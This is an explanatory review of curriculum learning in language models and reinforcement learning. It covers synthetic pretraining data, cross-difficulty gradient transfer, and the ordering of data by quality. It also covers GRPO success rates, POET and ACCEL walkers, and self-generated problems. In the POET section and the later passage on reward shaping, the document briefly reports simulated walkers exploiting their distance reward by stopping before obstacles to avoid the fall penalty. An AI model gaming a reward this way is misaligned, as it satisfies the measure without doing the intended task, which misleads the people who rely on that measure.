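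Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, trained tiny models, with 0.69 million weights, on strings of symbols generated by computer programs before training them on real text. The strings contained patterns such as nested brackets, sorting and simple logic, but no English. A language model repeatedly rewrote the program and kept the versions that best prepared the network for real text. After 2,000 steps on real text, perplexity was 0.78 to 1.55 points lower with the rewritten programs than with the other synthetic curricula. By 20,000 steps the gap was 0.06 to 0.14 points. Gu and colleagues conclude that the search mainly speeds up learning. At 10,000 steps, on one of the two collections of code, their networks did no better than networks trained without the symbols.

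### What practice at one level does to the others

Whether a curriculum works may depend on how much training at one difficulty level helps or harms performance at the others. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) presents a way to measure this. The paper studies fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a pretrained model on specific tasks.

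If a model takes a training step on problems of level j, the loss on level i changes by approximately

−η · g_i · g_j

where η is the learning rate and g_i and g_j are the gradients of the two levels. If the gradients point in similar directions, practice at one level helps the other. Dividing by the effect of practising level i directly gives what they call relative transfer:

Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

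Suppose a model has two weights, and its gradient is (2, 0) on easy problems and (1, 1) on hard ones. The dot product of the two gradients is 2, and each gradient's dot product with itself is 4 for the easy problems and 2 for the hard ones. A step on the hard problems therefore helps the easy ones half as much as a step on the easy ones would (2/4 = 0.5), while a step on the easy problems helps the hard ones as much as a step on the hard ones would (2/2 = 1). If the gradient on the hard problems were (−1, 1), training on them would undo some of what the model had learned about the easy ones.

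Ding and Ye fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model on three kinds of problem, using the same amount of training data for every schedule. The half-and-half schedule follows the curriculum but replaces half of each stage with problems of random difficulty. The figures are accuracies.

| Task | What makes a problem hard | Easy to hard | Half and half | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | More blank cells | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
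| Arithmetic word problems (iGSM) | More reasoning steps | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Programming (KodCode) | GPT solves it less often | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

No fixed schedule was best on all three tasks. At the end of the curriculum, when models trained only on the hardest problems, relative transfer to the easier levels was strong for sudoku and weak for the other two tasks. The sudoku model therefore kept improving on easy puzzles while training on hard ones, whereas the other models still needed some training on easier levels. The adaptive schedule uses relative transfer to divide training time. The more the current level helps the others, the larger its share, and most of the remaining time goes to the levels it helps least.

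This explains forgetting better than it explains learning. It shows why finishing on hard problems alone can be a bad idea, but the measurement from the last stage doesn't show whether the easy problems had prepared the model for the hard ones. Three tasks is also a small number for testing a general explanation, and the measurement takes extra computation because it needs gradients for every level.

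### Why developers save the best data for last

The controlled pretraining tests described here stop at 1.7 billion weights. Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, but the largest openly released ones have about a trillion weights, roughly 600 times as many. Larger models also train on far more text. The Pythia models read 300 billion tokens, while the open project Marin began its most recent large run with a pool of 25.25 trillion (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). The Marin team ran about a thousand small training experiments to decide how often the model should see each of 200 categories of text, grouped by topic and quality, but these experiments didn't test the order of the text.

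Many developers change the proportions of their training data partway through. Elgaar and Amiri note that the data mixture for Meta's Llama 3 changed during training, and that OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 had a shorter "mid-training" stage with more high-quality sources. The chip company NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model in three phases, with a varied mixture in the first and mainly high-quality collections, such as Wikipedia, in the other two (*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, 2025). *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also uses three stages, with more mathematics and code in each successive stage, and argues that quality matters less in the first because the model is mostly acquiring broad knowledge.

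*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) follows a similar plan for models of 6 billion and 20 billion weights. The models made four passes through 570 billion tokens of good web text and then trained on a mixture of worked examples, synthetic reasoning, code and mathematics.

These schedules order data by quality rather than difficulty, so they are not easy-to-hard curricula. A Wikipedia article can be easier to predict than a garbled web page. Among these reports, *ZGCM-1* (2026) comes closest to a true curriculum. Its first stage, of 0.99 trillion tokens, presented general text from simple to complex vocabulary. Code and mathematics were mixed in separately, because vocabulary is a poor measure of their difficulty. In a trial with a 7-billion-weight model, the bits needed to encode each byte fell from 0.97 to 0.94 for mathematics and from 1.99 to 0.81 for code, but rose by between 0.03 and 0.09 for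 general text.

The trial weakly supports a curriculum, because the model got slightly worse at the kind of text the developers had sorted and better at the kinds they hadn't. The developers also warn that the two figures for code come from unmatched samples, so only the direction of that change is informative.

Developers might save the best data for last because it builds on what the model learned earlier, or because a model remembers recent material best. The evidence better supports the second reason. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) divided the pretraining text by a quality score and varied when the best part appeared. Finishing with the best part improved the model whatever came first. Starting but not finishing with it did almost nothing, and finishing with the worst part usually made the model worse. If good early material had a lasting benefit, starting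 with it should have helped more. The paper offers another explanation, that using the best text early leaves worse text for the end.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also argues that the data most relevant to the final task should come last. It criticises methods that adjust the data mixture during training because they use the best data at the start and may then run out of it. It distinguishes relevance from difficulty and says there is little evidence that reordering helps when the training and test data are of the same kind.

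But recency doesn't explain everything, because the best data can also come too late. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) introduced specialised data, such as code, at points ranging from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into training, and varied its share of the mixture from then on. A large share helped when the data entered early but did harm when it entered late. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) likewise calls putting the highest-quality data at the very end "a flawed heuristic".

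Part of the reason may be the amount of specialised data. In a run of 120 billion tokens, a 20% share from the 12-billionth token onwards supplies 21.6 billion specialised tokens, while an 80% share from the 105-billionth supplies only 12 billion. The model may also have become less able to change by then, like the small image classifiers that Harwani and Zheng trained on random labels. These results favour introducing specialised data early enough for the model to learn from it and continuing to include it until training ends.

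None of these experiments shows whether the general text has to come first. To find out, an experimenter would train two models on the same general text, followed by the same specialised final phase, ordering the general text from basic to advanced for one model and shuffling it for the other.

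## Why are staged tasks more important in reinforcement learning?

Staged tasks matter more in reinforcement learning because a learner that never succeeds at a task gets no information about how to do better. It needs tasks that it can solve some of the time, and easy-to-hard stages are one way to provide them. Simulated walkers have mastered obstacle courses that they could not learn by direct practice, after training on a long series of other courses. In language models, having suitable tasks seems to matter more than the order they come in.

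### No success, no signal

In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the learner the right answer. The learner, usually called an agent, tries something and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The simplest method moves the weights w in the direction

r · ∇ log π_w(y|x)

where π_w(y|x) is the probability that the agent gives response y to task x, and r is the reward. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer changes nothing. In supervised learning, by contrast, the correct label corrects the network even when its answer is wrong.

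Suppose a language model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem, each with a 0.001 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. On average, the model would need more than 60 groups of 16 attempts to get one success. With a 0.2 chance per attempt, 97% of groups contain a success.

Problems can also be too easy. Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

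A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of 16 attempts are correct, A is +1.73 for each correct one and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the group contributes no gradient. The table shows how often a group contains both successes and failures.

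| Chance of success per attempt | Mixed group, 4 attempts | Mixed group, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.999 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

### Ways to choose the next task

The simplest curriculum fixes its stages in advance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares the number of samples needed for all the stages with the number needed for the final task alone. Its analysis assumes that early tasks are simpler and that the agent can move on from them with larger errors, so the early stages need fewer samples. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists two ways to rank problems, by how often the model solves them and by how complex the reasoning is.

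Fixed difficulty labels go out of date as a model improves. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tracked the difficulty of 1,495 grade-school maths problems while a small model trained. Of the 270 problems that started at medium difficulty, only 56 were still medium at the end. The ranking of problems by difficulty changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish, so the original order still roughly held.

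Another way is to keep measuring the success rate and choose tasks accordingly. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) do this in *LILO* by favouring questions whose outcomes vary most. For a success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. They report higher final accuracy in as little as a third of the training steps.

A second agent can also invent the tasks. A method called PAIRED rewards this agent for regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the learner's score, which it estimates by comparing two learners. The agent gets no reward for an impossible task because both learners fail, whereas an agent rewarded simply for the learner's failure could propose such tasks.

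### POET's walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that invents tasks while learning to solve them. Like Picbreeder, it has no final target. A small neural network steers a simulated two-legged walker across a course with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The reward is mostly for distance covered, with a penalty of 100 for falling. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

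POET works as follows:

1. Start with one flat course, paired with one network that has random weights.
2. Train each network a little on its own course.
3. At intervals, pick courses on which the paired network scores at least 200 and make altered copies, with wider gaps or higher stumps, for instance. Discard copies on which the network scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and add some of the rest to the list, giving priority to unfamiliar ones. When the list is full, drop the oldest courses.
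4. At intervals, test every network on the other courses. If a visiting network does better than the resident one, a copy of it takes over.
5. Return to step 2.

The training in step 2 uses evolution strategies, which try 512 slightly altered versions of the weights and move towards those that scored well.

Wang and colleagues then trained new networks directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same training method. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on a course with gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with stumps. These walkers did get a reward signal, but they learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, which avoids the penalty for falling.

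A hand-made curriculum did better. It started on flat ground and, each time the walker scored 200, moved the obstacles a step closer to those of the target course. Walkers trained this way often solved the easiest class of target courses but fell well short on the two harder classes.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. The hand-made curriculum got as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target, not counting the steps POET used on its other lines. The targets were also courses that POET had already solved, so a test on courses chosen beforehand might have given a different result. Woolley and Stanley's attempts to re-evolve the Picbreeder skull had a similar problem.

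When POET ran three times without copying networks between courses, it solved none of the hardest class. In one case, copying from a harder course to an easier one also helped. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees, and extra training didn't change that. Its descendant on a course with small stumps had to stand up to get over them. After POET copied the descendant's network back to the flat course and trained it further, that network scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. So the best order was not simply from easy to hard, and a person designing a curriculum for flat ground would probably not have thought of adding stumps.

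### Did the result hold up?

*Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up from the same laboratory, repeated the test with more varied landscapes. It took 15 target courses from five runs, solved early, midway or late in each run. It then trained agents on each target with two methods, evolution strategies and the widely used PPO, both directly and through a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%. Direct training and the curriculum both solved the early targets but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. The result is therefore not peculiar to one training method, though the test chose targets and set the budget in the same way as the original.

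Later work suggests that a series of generated tasks is useful but that POET's way of producing one is inefficient. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which repeatedly edits courses and keeps those with high regret. ACCEL solved many courses about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% of the simulated steps. The other methods in that test struggled, probably because most of the possible courses were no use for learning. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), PAIRED improved on the walking task when random search replaced its learned course designer, but still did worse than ACCEL. The way a system searches for tasks therefore matters a great deal, at least for walkers.

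### Reasoning in language models

Language models start reinforcement learning with far more ability than an agent that moves at random. Li and colleagues' model, with 1.5 billion weights, already solved the grade-school problems in 66% of attempts before reinforcement learning began, so a curriculum had little to add.

They compared ordinary GRPO with three curricula. One sorted the problems once, from easy to hard. Another trained only on problems that the model currently solved in three to five of eight attempts. The third, a staged curriculum, also used the model's current success rate, but moved from problems it solved in five to seven of eight attempts to ones it solved in one to three. The table gives accuracy on new problems, averaged over three runs.

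| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.44% |
| Sorted once, easy to hard | 65.22% |
| Medium difficulty throughout | 64.49% |
| Staged, up to problems solved 2–4 times out of 8 | 65.91% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates on problems solved 1–3 times | 64.05% |

The staged curriculum beat the fixed order by only three problems out of 1,319 in one run and five in another. It also throws away every group outside its current range after the model has written the answers, so counting only its weight updates understates the compute it uses. In the last row, accuracy fell in all three runs, even though problems solved one to three times out of eight do produce a gradient. A gradient alone therefore doesn't make a task useful. One possible reason is that more of the correct answers to very hard problems come from lucky guesses, and training then reinforces bad reasoning.

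*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) measured whether a model can solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, which is closer to a measure of exploration. More problems became solvable with the curriculum than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This measure is useful for rare successes, since a problem with a 0.001 chance of being solved per attempt has a 23% chance of being solved within 256.

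### A model that writes its own problems

*SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model together. One writes maths problems and the other tries each of them four times. The solver is rewarded for correct answers. If the problem is sound, the writer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds in half its attempts and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

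Only 475 of the 2,940 problems that passed the checks (16.2%) were useful, meaning that the solver's answers were a mixture of right and wrong. This share fell from 31.3% in the first tenth of the problems to 9.5% in the last, while the share that the solver always got right rose from 34.4% to 59.9%, so the writer was falling behind the solver. The writer also labelled each problem's difficulty in advance, but the labels hardly predicted usefulness, since about 16% to 17% of problems were useful whatever the label. Problems with harder labels were mainly less likely to be always solved and more likely to be never solved.

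Some of the shortage comes from making only four attempts per problem. A problem with a 0.2 chance of success on each attempt produces both successes and failures 59% of the time with four attempts and 97% of the time with 16, so many of the "useless" problems may have been learnable.

Average accuracy over eight maths tests rose from 72.36% before training to 75.85% with a fixed problem writer, and to 78.72% when the writer was trained too. More than half of the 2.87-point gain from training the writer comes from two small competition tests, where the final model solved four more problems out of 60. Training the writer raised the share of useful problems only from 13.7% to 14.5%, a small change to explain the gain. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the order of the problems mattered.

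### Stages against mixtures at equal cost

According to *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), many curricula for reasoning have beaten random sampling in comparisons that did not fix the total budget. This study fixed it at 220,000 problems. A model with 107 million weights first learned to answer short, simple puzzles about people and objects. Reinforcement learning then extended it to longer chains of events or to stories with more distractions. One version trained on all difficulty levels mixed together, another went through three stages from easy to hard, and a third went through six.

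The mixture beat three stages, and three stages beat six. This held for both kinds of difficulty, whether the model had to work out what follows from known events or work backwards to a missing one. The stages helped on the harder levels, but the model did worse elsewhere. Each stage left out the earlier levels, so forgetting probably explains much of the loss, and a curriculum that kept some easier problems might have done better. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, and the model is tiny by current standards.

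Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that sorted problems gave a score 0.78 points higher than unsorted ones, with the sorted order ahead in all three runs. But they reported the highest test score reached in each run, which hides any decline towards the end. Their test also contained only one kind of problem, so forgetting the easy levels would lower the score less.

*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports choosing problems by their current difficulty for the model. Its curriculum replaces mastered questions with harder ones. With 13,100 questions per epoch, it beat random sampling of 100,000, and it clearly outperformed random sampling when both used about the same amount of computing. Because the random baseline did not select questions at all, the gain could come from skipping useless questions, regardless of order.

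### Why an unordered mixture can work

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out how a mixture can supply its own order. In their model, a transformer can already carry out any single step of a calculation but has to learn which step comes next. Its only reward is for the right final answer. For a problem of L steps, the learning signal is proportional to

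Δᴸ · (1 − Δ)

where Δ is roughly how much better than chance the model is at each step. The first factor is tiny for long problems until the model is good at single steps, and the second shrinks as the model masters them. Using the same Δ for both lengths, which flatters the long problems, gives these signals:

| Δ | 5 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.0009 |
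| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0064 |

At first, the model learns only from the short problems. This learning also raises Δ on the long problems, which become the main source of training signal as the short ones stop providing it.

However, the gaps between levels must be small enough. In a simulation that mixed problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps, the model learned each length in turn. When the mix contained only 5-step and 35-step problems, it never learned the longer ones in the time allowed.

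Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to multiply. When they trained it only on five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero for 1,000 steps. When they mixed numbers of three to nine digits, the model learned one length after another and made some progress on nine digits. When they used only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero. They did not test a staged schedule, so the experiment shows that the intermediate problems were enough without one, but not that a schedule would have been slower.

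Training on a mixture of tasks wastes more computing when few of the tasks are useful. In the multiplication test, each of the seven lengths makes up a seventh of the problems, so some are always easy enough to learn from. The walkers could be trained on far more courses, most of them useless at any given moment, so a system that finds the useful ones can save an enormous amount of computing. Order helped in the parity experiments for much the same reason, since easy examples were rare.

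### What can replace a curriculum?

The crudest substitute for staged tasks is more attempts. A model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt needs about 693 attempts for a 50% chance of solving it at least once, and each tenfold drop in the chance of success multiplies that number by about ten.

Reward shaping gives credit for partial success, as Skinner did with his pigeon. The survey describes a method for training models to write code that first rewards the share of tests a program passes and later only complete success. A program that passes three tests out of ten then earns 0.3 instead of nothing, so the model has something to improve on. But partial rewards can also lead a model to settle for partial success. The walkers' reward for distance was a form of shaping, and they learned to stop in front of a gap.

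Demonstrations can remove the need to start with easier problems. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, a model that sees the correct result of every step learns to solve problems far too long for reinforcement learning from final answers alone. A less demanding method provides only the beginning of a solution. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem in about one attempt in 1,000. Given the first eight steps, it succeeds one time in four. Gradually shortening the given part is itself a curriculum, which starts with the last steps of the problem and works backwards.

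Pretraining already gives language models a substitute for staged tasks. Huang and colleagues' larger model, with 4 billion weights, learned five- and six-digit multiplication directly, but the smaller one could not learn five-digit multiplication that way. Pretraining raises the limit on what a model can learn directly, and a curriculum can help only with problems beyond that limit. That may be why Li and colleagues gained less than a point by sorting grade-school problems, while POET's walkers, which started with random weights, could hardly get past the first obstacle without other courses to learn from.
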